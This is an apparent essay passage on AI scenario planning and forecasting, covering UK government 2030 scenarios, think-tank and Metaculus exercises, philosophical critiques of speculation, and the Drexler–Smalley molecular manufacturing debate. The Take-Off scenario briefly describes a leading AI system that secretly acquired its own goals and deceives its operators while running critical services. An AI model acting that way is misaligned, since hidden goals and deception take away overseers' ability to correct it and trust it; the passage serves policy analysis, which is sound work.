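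The office worked quickly to be ready for an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. It left out any action by the British government so that officials could test their own policies against the scenarios, and it deliberately included no largely favourable future. It named some "low regret" measures that would help in all five scenarios, such as teaching people to use AI safely and working with other countries. These measures are sensible, but most officials could have thought of them without the scenarios.

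The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced this set in June. It treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5. A high score for distribution means many companies and countries compete and access is cheap. A high score for security means AI does what its operators intend and misuse is limited.

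| Future in 2030 | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough. Slow Burn scores 2 for distribution in the office's annex but 3 in the main text. Even in a scenario that scores 1 for capability, AI is substantially better in 2030 than in mid-2026.

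In the Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data are scarce. AI writes nearly all code but is weak at open-ended work, and most of the people who lose their jobs are junior staff. In the Open Frontier scenario, AI is equally capable, but models that anyone can download have almost caught up with the best private ones. Businesses and criminals both gain cheap tools, and operators occasionally lose control of a system.

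In two of the scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people in charge of most work. Unemployment is stable, and allies agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, and only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. British growth suffers because the unemployed spend less and the profits go abroad. In a third scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading system has secretly acquired goals of its own and already runs critical services, while rivalry between the United States and China leads officials to dismiss warnings.

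The futures in each of two pairs thus have the same capability score but differ in most other respects. Comparing them lets an official see how much depends on ownership, law and trade even if the technology develops identically.

### Checking one pair and testing one policy

Adoption and job displacement show how a consistency check works. Both can be low, or both can be high. High adoption with low displacement is also possible if AI mostly helps workers do more, as in Augmented Growth. But low adoption with high displacement is implausible, because employers can hardly replace large numbers of workers with systems that they use for a few tasks and barely trust. An analyst would therefore rule out combinations that score 1 for adoption and 5 for displacement, which removes 625 of the 15,625 combinations that six five-point scales allow.

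Less extreme pairings need judgement. The office notes that even uneven adoption could displace many workers if the few industries that use AI heavily are large employers. Its 2023 scenario about mass automation scored only 3 for use. The office raised the score to 5 in the successor scenario, reasoning that many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread.

Policymakers can then test a policy against the finished futures. To illustrate with a test the office did not carry out, suppose the government plans a public data centre to run AI for hospitals, courts and tax offices.

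In Slow Burn, factors other than computing power limit the use of AI, so much of the centre might stand idle. The centre does much better in Open Frontier, where it can run free models almost as good as any, and where conflict in East Asia has made chips scarce. But attackers generally have the advantage in that future, and a site that serves both hospitals and courts would need expensive protection. In Augmented Growth, demand for AI has outgrown the electricity grid, and the centre is valuable if it secured its connection early. In Transformation Economy, free models are about 18 months behind, so the centre needs a licence from one of the two American companies. In Take-Off, Washington decides which allies get the best systems and when. Running every service on one model could also put them all under a system that is deceiving its operators.

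The government might respond by securing the grid connection now, negotiating licences before it builds, and making sure each service can switch models or run without AI. A single forecast of growing demand would have supported building the centre but might not have prompted any of these changes.

### Other ways of choosing the futures

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, began with 25 factors and kept nine. Each of the nine either happens or does not, which gives 512 combinations, and the staff reduced these to about ten. Some of their exclusions are debatable. They ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI can greatly speed up AI research, because they thought governments would not otherwise see AI as a national security priority. But governments might start racing well before such an AI exists because they expect someone to build it. The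 staff also left out futures in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They considered misuse more relevant to policy, though they did not think its absence unlikely.

CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. In the first, Plateau, AI runs short of good data and settles into narrow uses. One ending is a calm period of cheap, local AI, and the other is a wave of automated hacking after someone removes the safeguards from a downloadable model. The shared beginning helps readers see where the two futures diverge. This is harder to see in the British scenarios, which are snapshots of 2030.

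Convergence Analysis asks whether a strategy prevents human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It recommends judging strategies against threat models, which describe how such a catastrophe could happen, and theories of victory, which describe how people could avoid one. A theory of victory should include a way to keep reducing the risk, because a constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century. The group also explains why planners should consider factors together. If AI turned out to be easy to make safe, AGI in five years might be better than AGI in twenty because people would get the benefits sooner, even though a planner looking only at timing might prefer the later date.

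Larger studies soon become unmanageable. One study that the group reviewed had 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations, so its researchers used expert forecasts to find four representative futures. Planners can also fix the value of the most disputed factor and study the rest. At a conference in October 2024, Convergence Analysis and the forecasting platform Metaculus gave 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters three levels of AI capability for 2030 and asked them to work out the economic effects.

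In 2023 Metaculus combined scenarios with probabilities at a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030. In one, society halts AI at roughly the level of GPT-5. In another, a single superintelligence under international control prevents rivals. In the third, people hand more and more decisions to AI until the population starts to fall, unnoticed by most people. In the fourth, a secret project leads to human extinction. About 20 forecasters and specialists then gave probabilities for events and policies that could lead toward or away from these scenarios, rather than for the scenarios themselves.

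One question was about AI agents that improve the software through which they act. The median forecast was a 90% chance of this without a law restricting how such agents call language models, and 67% with one. Participants gave such a law only a 7% chance of passing by 2027, which makes the overall chance of self-improvement about 88%. If campaigners could raise the chance of the law to 50%, the overall figure would fall to about 79%. A funder can compare that reduction with the cost of the campaign, but could not do so using a scenario without numbers. The calculation assumes that the law causes the whole difference between the two forecasts, though a country that passes such a law may be more careful in other ways too. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned against treating the figures as authoritative.

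### Whether to attach probabilities

The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely its futures are, and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. CFG considered including probabilities but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously. If a report gives one future a 45% chance and another 5%, a busy minister may read only the first, and planners would again be relying on a single forecast. The British office's five futures are also not mutually exclusive, and it expects the real future to mix elements of several, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%.

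Forecasters reply that a planner who spends more on one future than on another has already weighted them. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios for its own planning, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It therefore gave the two slow futures a weight of zero for that exercise. Giving all five equal attention would also weight them, with 40% on a slowdown only because the office wrote two slow futures. The office also makes its own forecasts. In its key findings, it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, which counts against Open Frontier.

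Shell's planners also judged likelihoods, and the success that made scenario planning famous depended partly on a confident forecast. Wack called the A family the most likely outcome, and by 1973 his team had dropped the B family and treated a disruption as certain, leaving open only its timing, its size and people's reactions.

An official can adopt a policy that does well in every future without estimating any probabilities, but most policies do better in some futures than in others. Suppose a data centre costs £2 billion, and is worth £5 billion if computing power becomes scarce and nothing if it does not. It pays off on average only if the chance of scarcity is above 40%. A government that builds it to save money is assuming the chance is at least that high, even if nobody has stated a number.

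Planners can answer that they choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Wack's team did something similar in 1973, when it added two scenarios in which the oil crisis came 5 or 15 years late, to see how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The government would waste £2 billion if it built the centre and didn't need it, but would miss a net gain of £3 billion if it needed the centre and hadn't built it. The planners would therefore choose to build, without having to estimate a probability. But they would make the same choice if the chance of scarcity were 1%, when the centre would lose £1.95 billion on average. The result also depends on which futures they included.

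Convergence Analysis favours scenario planning, but accepts that most strategies will work in some futures and fail in others, and that someone then has to judge which futures are more likely. It suggests using scenarios to identify which questions are worth forecasting. Petrini and Erkers took a similar approach for the Foresight Institute, pairing their AI scenarios with forecasting questions on Metaculus.

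The probability estimate often does not have to be precise. Suppose forecasters put the chance of scarcity anywhere between 10% and 70%. That range doesn't settle whether to build the whole centre, because the break-even probability, 40%, lies in the middle of it. But suppose the government could spend £200 million now on a site and a grid connection, wait to spend the other £1.8 billion until a shortage begins, and still finish in time. This smaller step pays off on average if the chance of scarcity is above about 6%, so every forecaster would support it.

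## The case that such speculation misleads

Some philosophers and historians think that people who study unbuilt technologies make it too easy for governments to justify spending money on problems that may never arise, such as buying land for a data centre in case computing power runs short. In their view, forecasts and scenarios can make a mere possibility look like a fact, which then draws attention away from present problems.

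### Nordmann's "if and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, made this argument about nanotechnology, when ethicists were debating whether it would let people live indefinitely or connect their brains to machines. He criticised the opponents of these technologies as much as the enthusiasts, because both took their arrival for granted. One of his examples concerns ageing, and the reasoning he objects to goes roughly like this:

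1. A speaker starts with a possibility: "If medicine could stop people from ageing..." Nobody can object, because the speaker hasn't claimed that this will happen.
2. The speaker adds a consequence: "...then withholding the treatment would be like letting people die." This may well be true.
3. The speaker concludes that anyone who opposes the research today is letting people die. This follows only if the research has a real chance of success within a relevant time, which nobody has shown.
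4. Ethicists and journalists debate the conclusion, and their debate makes the technology look more credible, even when they argue against it.
5. People have only so much time for ethical questions, so they spend less of it on technologies already in use.

The mistake is in the third step, where the "if" disappears. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where people first asked whether it was real and then how to stop it, and nobody began with the ethics of life under water.

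He also shows how extrapolating a trend can hide the "if". In 2002 paralysed patients could spell out words through a brain implant at 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 at 40 bits, or five letters. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, "a similar rate of progress" might let such patients communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Speech runs at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 6,000 bits if each letter takes eight. Patients would need more than 600 years to reach that speed if the rate kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year, but would reach it in about 2013 if the rate kept rising twentyfold every four years.

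Nordmann doubted that there was a relevant trend to extend, because controlling a device by concentrating is different from transmitting a thought. In 2023 a Stanford team reported an implant that turned a woman's attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute. The workshop was therefore nearly right about speed, but the implant reads the brain's signals for moving the mouth, so Nordmann's distinction still holds.

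Nordmann argued that ethicists were meanwhile neglecting deep-brain stimulation, which already altered patients' moods, and radio tags that let buildings track people and objects. Armin Grunwald quotes a similar 2009 complaint by Nordmann and Arie Rip, and observes that if it is correct, large parts of nanotechnology ethics are misguided. However, Nordmann does not measure how much attention the speculation diverts, and some people it attracts might otherwise have ignored the ethics of technology.

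### Unlikely events and the cost of ignoring them

An unlikely event can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of causing £1 trillion of damage, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard is then worth up to £5 billion. This argument includes what Nordmann found missing, an estimate of how likely the "if" is.

But that argument is only as reliable as the 1% estimate. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such records exist for superintelligence. If a writer may choose any small probability and any enormous loss, the same arithmetic supports preparing for anything. Nordmann complained, in a passage quoted in Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, that he was "overtaxed" as a citizen if he had to prepare for everything the laws of nature allow. Exploratory engineering alone doesn't solve this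 problem, because it can show that many devices are possible without ranking them by urgency.

Deciding not to prepare also involves a forecast. A government that spends nothing on AI safeguards is betting that dangerous AI is far away, or that there will be time to act later. In response, Nordmann proposes starting with the research that people are funding now and asking whether the visions behind it are credible and would solve a recognised problem.

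By that test, superintelligence has become a fair subject. Nordmann criticised Bostrom for writing that picturing 2050 without human-level AI meant making "a big assumption". He called the prospect incredible and argued that being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to take it seriously. He had a point about the logic, but there is now much more evidence. Leading companies are openly trying to build such AI, and the expert panel's answers in spring 2026 implied a chance of about 40% by 2050. Molecular manufacturing has attracted far less investment.

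A timeline written as a probability distribution also protects against the mistake in the third step, because the "if" remains in it as a probability. Scenarios give less protection because they describe the event as happening, and a reader may forget that the authors thought it would probably happen later or not at all.

Nordmann did not object to speculation as a thought experiment. Philosophers learn from imaginary cases, he wrote, but "do not take them seriously enough to believe them". Diane Michelfelder (2011) claims more for speculation in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, arguing that it can reveal neglected values, suggest new ways to frame an issue and let people ask questions that would otherwise go unasked.

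### Carrico on timelines and transcendence

Dale Carrico, who taught political theory and rhetoric in California, thinks even arguing about dates concedes too much. On his blog, Amor Mundi (2009), he accused transhumanists of answering conceptual criticism with "technical" disputes about timelines. He wrote that wanting to escape error, weakness and death is not like debating how to land a rocket on the Moon or cure polio. Engineers know what would count as a landing, but he doubts anyone can say what would count as escaping human limits.

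*Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico, 2013) traces three transhumanist hopes to the traditional attributes of God. Superintelligence corresponds to knowing everything, greatly enhanced bodies and lifespans to being all-powerful, and limitless material abundance to being perfectly good. *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (Carrico, 2007) points out that theologians never reconciled these attributes, because unlimited power kept conflicting with unlimited knowledge. If the transhumanist versions are just as incoherent, even a carefully calculated date for their arrival is meaningless.

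He thinks the vision also has political effects. It replaces ordinary questions about who gets healthcare with a project to defeat death, and the prospect of abundance for all makes it seem unnecessary to argue about how to share what there is. Writing several scenarios doesn't help, in his view, because it reduces politics to choosing among options written by people who already have power.

One transhumanist answered Carrico by embracing all three goals and asking how to achieve them. Carrico quoted the post in *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* (Amor Mundi, 2009) and replied that the goals were not the sort of thing anyone achieves. Another transhumanist, Lincoln Cannon, agreed in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009) that the absolutes and exaggerations were nonsense but denied that transhumanism depended on them.

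Recent forecasts mostly avoid the charge of incoherence because they define milestones such as the Automated Coder and the expert panel's AGI by how useful a system is at work, which requires nothing like omniscience. Carrico's objection is stronger against claims about what comes afterward, such as an end to all disease or scarcity.

In Amor Mundi's *Nanosantalogical Feasibility* (2007), he accepts that if the mind is not supernatural, science should in principle be able to describe it. But he also objects when enthusiasts jump from that premise to the conclusion that an artificial mind will be built within twenty years. In 2013 he added that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was no more likely to produce superintelligence soon than a growing pile of abacuses. More chips alone would not have been enough, but the comparison looks weaker now that developers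 have used them to train systems that complete programming tasks that take skilled people hours.

### Technological determinism

In *Small, but Determined* (2004), the historian of science Cyrus Mody found a similar leap in the way people talked about nanotechnology. He treated it as a case of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own internal logic and then determines how society is organised. Advocates pointed out that living cells are tiny machines that have transformed the Earth. They concluded that artificial ones must be possible, that scientific progress would inevitably produce them, and that they would transform society just as thoroughly.

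The existence of cells supports only the claim about possibility. Historians of technology have found that engineers usually have several workable designs to choose from, and that users adapt the result to purposes of their own. Mody also notes that nanotechnologists, more than most scientists, work on simulated devices that nobody has made yet. (He suspects, too, that talk of inevitability helps to recruit the people and institutions that then make it seem true.)

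The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished technological predictions, which describe what will happen if people build something a certain way, from prophecies about events that nobody can prevent. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity on the border between the two. Exploratory engineering fits the first category well. A timeline is closer to prophecy the less it allows for people choosing differently.

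Mody's criticism applies more to some futurists than to others. Drexler carefully separated what can happen from what will, but his First Law, that technology moves toward the limits of physical law, sounds determinist. The British government's scenarios don't sound determinist, because in them equally capable AI can lead to very different societies.

### The politics in a forecast

The political theorist Apolline Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mostly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence. She found three ideas of the future, each based on a different strand of liberal politics. In the Promethean future, liberty matters most, and individuals use technology to free themselves from every limit. The spontaneous future emerges unplanned from many people's choices, because markets combine knowledge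 that no planner has. In the scalar future, people add up everyone's long-term interests and act on the total.

Bell and Taillandier's later essay describes people who illustrate the differences. The futurist F.M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, hoped that implanted computers would help abolish death. Max More drew on the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek, and many of his fellow Extropians wanted private contracts to replace the state altogether. Bostrom wanted governments to cooperate to prevent extinction, and suggested that a single decision-making power, which he called a singleton, might one day serve everyone's interests. In the 1920s, Haldane and Bernal had expected equally drastic changes to human biology, but as socialists they also wanted to abolish capitalism.

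Since the same predicted technology has suited such different politics, a prediction can be correct whatever its author's politics, but that doesn't make it neutral in every respect. The estimate of a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 reflects a choice to ask about staffing at AI companies rather than, say, wages, and an assumption that nobody would slow development down. People who accept the estimate can also disagree about how to respond. An admirer of markets might want to remove obstacles to AI, while someone adding up interests over centuries might want a treaty.

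Definitions can contain political choices too. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, an overview of AI speculation, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) objects to Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which covers failure to reach technological maturity as well as extinction. By Grba's reading, a fair and sustainable society that lasted indefinitely without major technical progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear holocaust. A donor who takes the phrase to mean only extinction might fund a goal they do not share.

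That objection doesn't depend on who wrote the definition, but much of Grba's essay is about the people involved. He argues that vague ideas of AGI and superintelligence serve the AI industry, that science fiction and religious longing shaped those ideas, and that computer scientists often lack psychological maturity. None of this shows that a particular estimate is wrong. Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation is correct even though he drew inspiration from a Russian thinker who wanted science to resurrect the dead.

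Scott Alexander made a similar point in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017). A critic had listed better quality of life through medical breakthroughs among the technologies that only white men could want, and Alexander asked what someone housebound by chronic pain would think of that. Motives do matter, though, when readers cannot check the work. If a company redacts its evidence, or a forecaster picks the key inputs by judgement, readers can reasonably ask what they stand to gain.

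### Ćirković's reply to Becker

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacked transhumanism, space settlement and research on extinction risks as an ideology of Silicon Valley billionaires. The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered him in a polemical review, *The penalty of Adams* (2026).

Ćirković accuses Becker of contradicting himself. He argues that nobody needs regulation to prevent superintelligent AI if it is impossible, and nobody needs to warn that space settlement will drain resources if humans will never leave Earth. The objection about space fails because people can waste a fortune on something impossible, as investors in perpetual-motion machines have done. The objection about AI works only against someone who wants regulation purely to stop superintelligence. A critic who thinks superintelligence is impossible can consistently want to restrain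 the companies trying to build it because of the harm they do along the way.

Ćirković defends future-oriented thinking mainly by arguing that extinction would rule out all further choices, including the ones Becker wants people to make. This is a good reason for somebody to study the dangers, but it doesn't show which dangers are real. Ćirković worries about supervolcanoes and engineered pandemics, yet he calls the idea that advanced AI will exterminate humanity "unsupported nonsense". People who agree that survival matters therefore still have to argue about how likely each danger is.

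Becker also says that most of humanity's greatest problems are social and need social solutions. Ćirković replies, following the novelist Ursula Le Guin, that technology properly includes all the ways people deal with the material world, so social solutions are technological too. Carrico defines technology almost as broadly, counting clothes and language, but concludes that nobody can sensibly be for or against technology in general. Neither definition helps a government decide whether to fund a laboratory or a housing programme.

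They also disagree about Mars. Becker argues that even if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were approaching, people would be safer on Earth than in the kind of base Elon Musk wants to build, because the base would die without supplies. Ćirković objects that this judges all future settlements by one early plan. He says settlers will "almost certainly" become self-sufficient eventually, and will do so sooner if they start sooner. He doesn't say how long that would take, but refers readers to other authors. The case for starting now depends on the assumption that settlers will become self-sufficient, and a reader who accepts it without checking those authors' estimates makes the mistake Nordmann described of treating an "if" as a fact.

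## Does physical possibility tell us what will be built?

Nordmann wanted people to check whether an "if" was credible before they argued about what followed from it. Molecular manufacturing is the most developed case of exploratory engineering, so it shows how far such checking can go. Drexler wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), under Marvin Minsky at MIT and turned it into *Nanosystems* a year later.

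### The factory in *Nanosystems*

In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and chemists steer the result by choosing the ingredients and conditions. Drexler proposed attaching reactive molecules to machines that would press them against a workpiece at chosen points, which he called mechanosynthesis. Open Philanthropy's investigation of the field lists the main performance claims. The machines would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, less than the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours).

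A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so a single device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years. To finish in 10,000 seconds, the factory would need about five million billion devices. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) gives the mass of Drexler's positioning arm as about 10^-19 kilograms, so that many arms would weigh only about half a gram, excluding their bases, power supplies and controls. Small devices would make tiny blocks, larger ones would join the blocks into bigger blocks, and so on up to the finished product.

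The arm is about 100 nm long and 35 nm wide and contains about four million atoms. Rotating shafts extend and tilt it. Its tip moves at only one centimetre a second, but the arm can operate at a high rate because the distances are short. The tip covers 10 nm in a millionth of a second.

Heat makes everything jitter, and in a machine this small the jitter might put molecules in the wrong place. To estimate it, an engineer can treat the arm as a spring. Its typical (root-mean-square) displacement in any one direction is

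displacement = √(*kT* / stiffness)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, *kT* is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. In an article that Nanowerk republished, Drexler assumes a stiffness of at least 20 newtons per metre. The displacement is then about 0.014 nm, roughly a tenth of the 0.15 nm error that he says a typical operation can tolerate.

Bending the arm by the full 0.15 nm takes ½ × 20 × (1.5 × 10^-10)² joules, or about 54 times *kT*. The chance that the tip is that far to one side at a random moment is about e^-54, which is less than one in 10^23. If the real arm were a quarter as stiff, the jitter would only double, but the energy needed would fall to about 14 *kT* and the chance would rise to about one in a million. An arm performing a million operations a second might then make a mistake every second.

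If the arm is as stiff as Drexler calculated, heat alone would not prevent it from positioning a molecule accurately. Most of the dispute has been about whether the molecule would react as intended once it arrived.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. In September 2001 he published *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* in Scientific American. According to its subtitle, Drexler's tiny robots would never appear.

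Smalley argued that a chemical reaction involves 5 to 15 atoms moving together in a space about one nanometre across. To control the reaction, a robot would need a separate manipulator for each atom. The manipulators would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, because the atoms at the tip would bond to the atom being carried and often wouldn't release it in the right place.

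Drexler replied in open letters, and he and Smalley concluded the argument in Chemical & Engineering News, in an exchange introduced by Baum (2003) in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose bonds hold their atoms in place. Freitas and Merkle add that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. Experimenters had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a very sharp tip over a surface.

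As for sticky fingers, Drexler proposed one reaction in which the tool could let go. The tool pushes a reactive carbon group into the workpiece, twists through 90 degrees to break one of its two bonds with the carbon, and pulls away to break the other. Freitas and Merkle accept that some reactions would leave the molecule stuck to the tool, but say a designer can avoid those. They also point out that ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells, join molecules one at a time in a set order without either problem.

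Smalley then changed his argument. He said that if the machines worked like ribosomes and enzymes (the proteins that speed up reactions in cells), they would need water, and chemistry in water can't produce steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and industrial processes already make diamond and semiconductors without water.

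In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together would usually cause a reaction other than the desired one. The atoms have to follow a particular path, and controlling it would take something very like an enzyme, which would need a liquid around it. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably without something like an enzyme to be "very, very short".

Smalley was wrong about water if he meant that all precise chemistry needs it. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) notes that even in nature, the protein complex that releases oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. In a June 2004 letter, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse this part of Smalley's argument. But Smalley's point about the short list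 still holds. Drexler needs enough reliable reactions to build all the parts of a factory, and he supported his claim to have them with calculations, which Smalley did not examine in detail. Neither man had an experiment that could settle the question.

### Friction, jitter and missing parts

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, read *Nanosystems* and found no obvious errors. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he says the proposals do not plainly break any physical law, but he thinks people who expect such machines soon have badly underestimated the difficulties.

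One difficulty is the force between surfaces. If a machine is shrunk a million times in every direction, its surface area relative to its volume grows a million times. Forces that hardly matter in a gearbox can then make parts stick or drag. A second difficulty is Brownian motion, the constant random movement that heat causes in small objects. Jones thinks both problems will be worst for machines that have to work in ordinary surroundings rather than in a very cold vacuum.

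Freitas and Merkle reply that the physicist Richard Feynman raised the problem of sticking in 1959, and that Drexler analysed it in 1987 and again in *Nanosystems*. Experimenters demonstrated low friction between suitable surfaces in 2004, according to Rintamaki's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024). That supports Drexler's general idea of dry sliding parts, but a factory would need low friction in a huge number of bearings of many shapes.

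Jones also objects that Drexler left many vital components as black boxes, specifying what they must do but not how. For example, the four million atoms in the positioning arm do not include the base, the power supply or the control system. Until someone designs a part, readers cannot check its stiffness as they can the arm's.

Cells show that molecular machines are possible, as Drexler had argued, but Jones points out that the machines in cells work on different principles from Drexler's designs. Drexler's parts are stiff, while proteins are flexible and operate in water amid constant jostling. Cells are therefore much better evidence for artificial machines that resemble proteins than for a diamond factory. Drexler prefers to begin with soft machines and use them to build stiffer ones, but Jones sees no clear way to do this.

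Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves single atoms in his laboratory, joined the discussion below Jones's article. He warned that on many materials, the atoms at a freshly exposed surface rearrange their bonds, so they would not be where a machine's design requires them. Diamond coated with hydrogen is one of the few exceptions, and he praised Drexler for choosing it. His warning gives some support to Smalley's suspicion that few reactions are usable, but it weakens Drexler's case less because *Nanosystems* needs only a narrow range of materials.

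Moriarty also complained that nobody had carried out a single step of mechanosynthesis as Drexler described it. In 1990, IBM researchers spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, but those atoms rested loosely on very cold metal. Drexler's factory would have to form strong bonds in three dimensions at room temperature.

### What outside reviewers concluded

The US Congress asked for an official opinion, and the National Research Council devoted about four pages to large-scale manufacturing of this kind. The committee said the machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency at the same time. The more parts a product has, the more errors it is likely to contain. Drexler suggests the error rate could be as low as one in 10^15 operations. If each operation placed one atom, a kilogram of carbon would still contain about 50 billion errors,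 so the product would have to work despite them.

The committee found no flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not rely on them. It concluded that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended experiments. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* emphasised the recommendation. Drexler later mentioned the review alongside his claim that engineering analysis "shows" such manufacturing can be done, a claim the committee had not accepted.

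Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and reported no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy gives this verdict limited weight because only two pages of the society's report covered the subject, and they seemed to be about Drexler's earlier idea of tiny mobile assemblers, not the factories in *Nanosystems*.

Open Philanthropy investigated atomically precise manufacturing in about 2015. It interviewed Drexler, Jones, Moriarty, Chris Phoenix and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, but did not try to judge the physics. Most of the five found it plausible that some form of the technology was possible in principle, but they disagreed about which parts of the proposal were realistic. None suggested that the exchange with Smalley had settled the matter. Drexler and Phoenix thought a form powerful enough to change society might be possible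 within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The other three expected it to take longer.

Jacob Rintamaki, a Stanford student who hoped to show that the technology could work, began a chapter-by-chapter review in 2024 and published comments on the first five chapters. Rintamaki thought the mathematics seemed to work "enough to be interesting", but doubted that the machines would be as fast or as strong as Drexler claimed. The chapter on heat and jitter held up well. Rintamaki concluded that friction was the bigger worry, because researchers had since discovered that moving parts can lose energy in ways Drexler had not anticipated.

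Rintamaki thought that a million operations a second looked reasonable, but that building a kilogram in a few hours remained in doubt because nobody had come close to joining small blocks into larger ones in the way the design requires. Drexler's figure for the power density of electric motors is so high that 100 cubic metres of them would handle as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Rintamaki found this figure believable only for microscopic motors.

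The review also contains mistakes, some of which readers corrected. The reviewer writes gigapascals instead of pascals, which makes the claimed strength of materials a billion times too high, and then doubts the claim. The original figure, 50 gigapascals, is far above the strength of steel but within the range theorists calculate for perfect diamond. An unfinished review by one student does not replace the independent scientific assessment Drexler requested in 2003, but few specialists have tried to provide one.

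### What experimenters have done

Rintamaki divides the route to a factory into five milestones: any form of mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and a visible product. By that account, experimenters had reached only the first by early 2024. In 2003 a Japanese group used an atomic force microscope, which senses a surface with a fine tip, to pick up single silicon atoms and put them back. They worked in a near-perfect vacuum at 78 kelvin (about −195°C).

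This is good evidence that a mechanical tip can break and form strong bonds at a chosen site, so sticky fingers are not a universal barrier. But the result is far short of a machine that does the same thing a million times a second without supervision. In 2008 a theoretical study described a minimal set of tools for building diamond, and Rintamaki found no published experiment that directly followed it up. Two papers from 2021 and 2023 dealt with lifting and placing single atoms, not building structures. The design software that Drexler announced in 2025 does not replace the missing experiments.

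People disagree about why progress has been slow. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the lack of agreement about feasibility was holding the field back, while Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science. Both could be right. The US government was spending more than $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology by 2015, but it had no focused programme to build anything like Drexler's factory.

### A feasible design may not be worth building

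Robin Hanson accepts the physics but objects to what Drexler adds to it. In a 2013 Overcoming Bias post, he guessed that technology had come 10% to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no visible acceleration, and concluded that one to three centuries remained. At a steady pace, his percentages imply about 60 to 240 more years, so the low end is sooner than he said.

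Drexler expected sudden change because he thought mature molecular factories would do everything quickly, including making more factories. Hanson replied that this doesn't mean the factories will arrive quickly. Jet aircraft can circle the world in days, but the first country to industrialise did not start with jets, so it could not use them to conquer everyone else. One of Hanson's readers answered that advanced AI could speed up the research. If so, predicting when the factories will arrive requires a forecast about AI, which calculations about molecular machines can't provide.

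Jones raises an economic objection. An engineer has to ask whether a possible technology is also practical, and must compare it with what competitors will offer when it is ready, perhaps decades later. He expects Drexler's diamond machines to fail that test, because many of the most valuable uses of nanotechnology are in computing, energy and medicine, where the strength of diamond matters less and other methods may succeed first.

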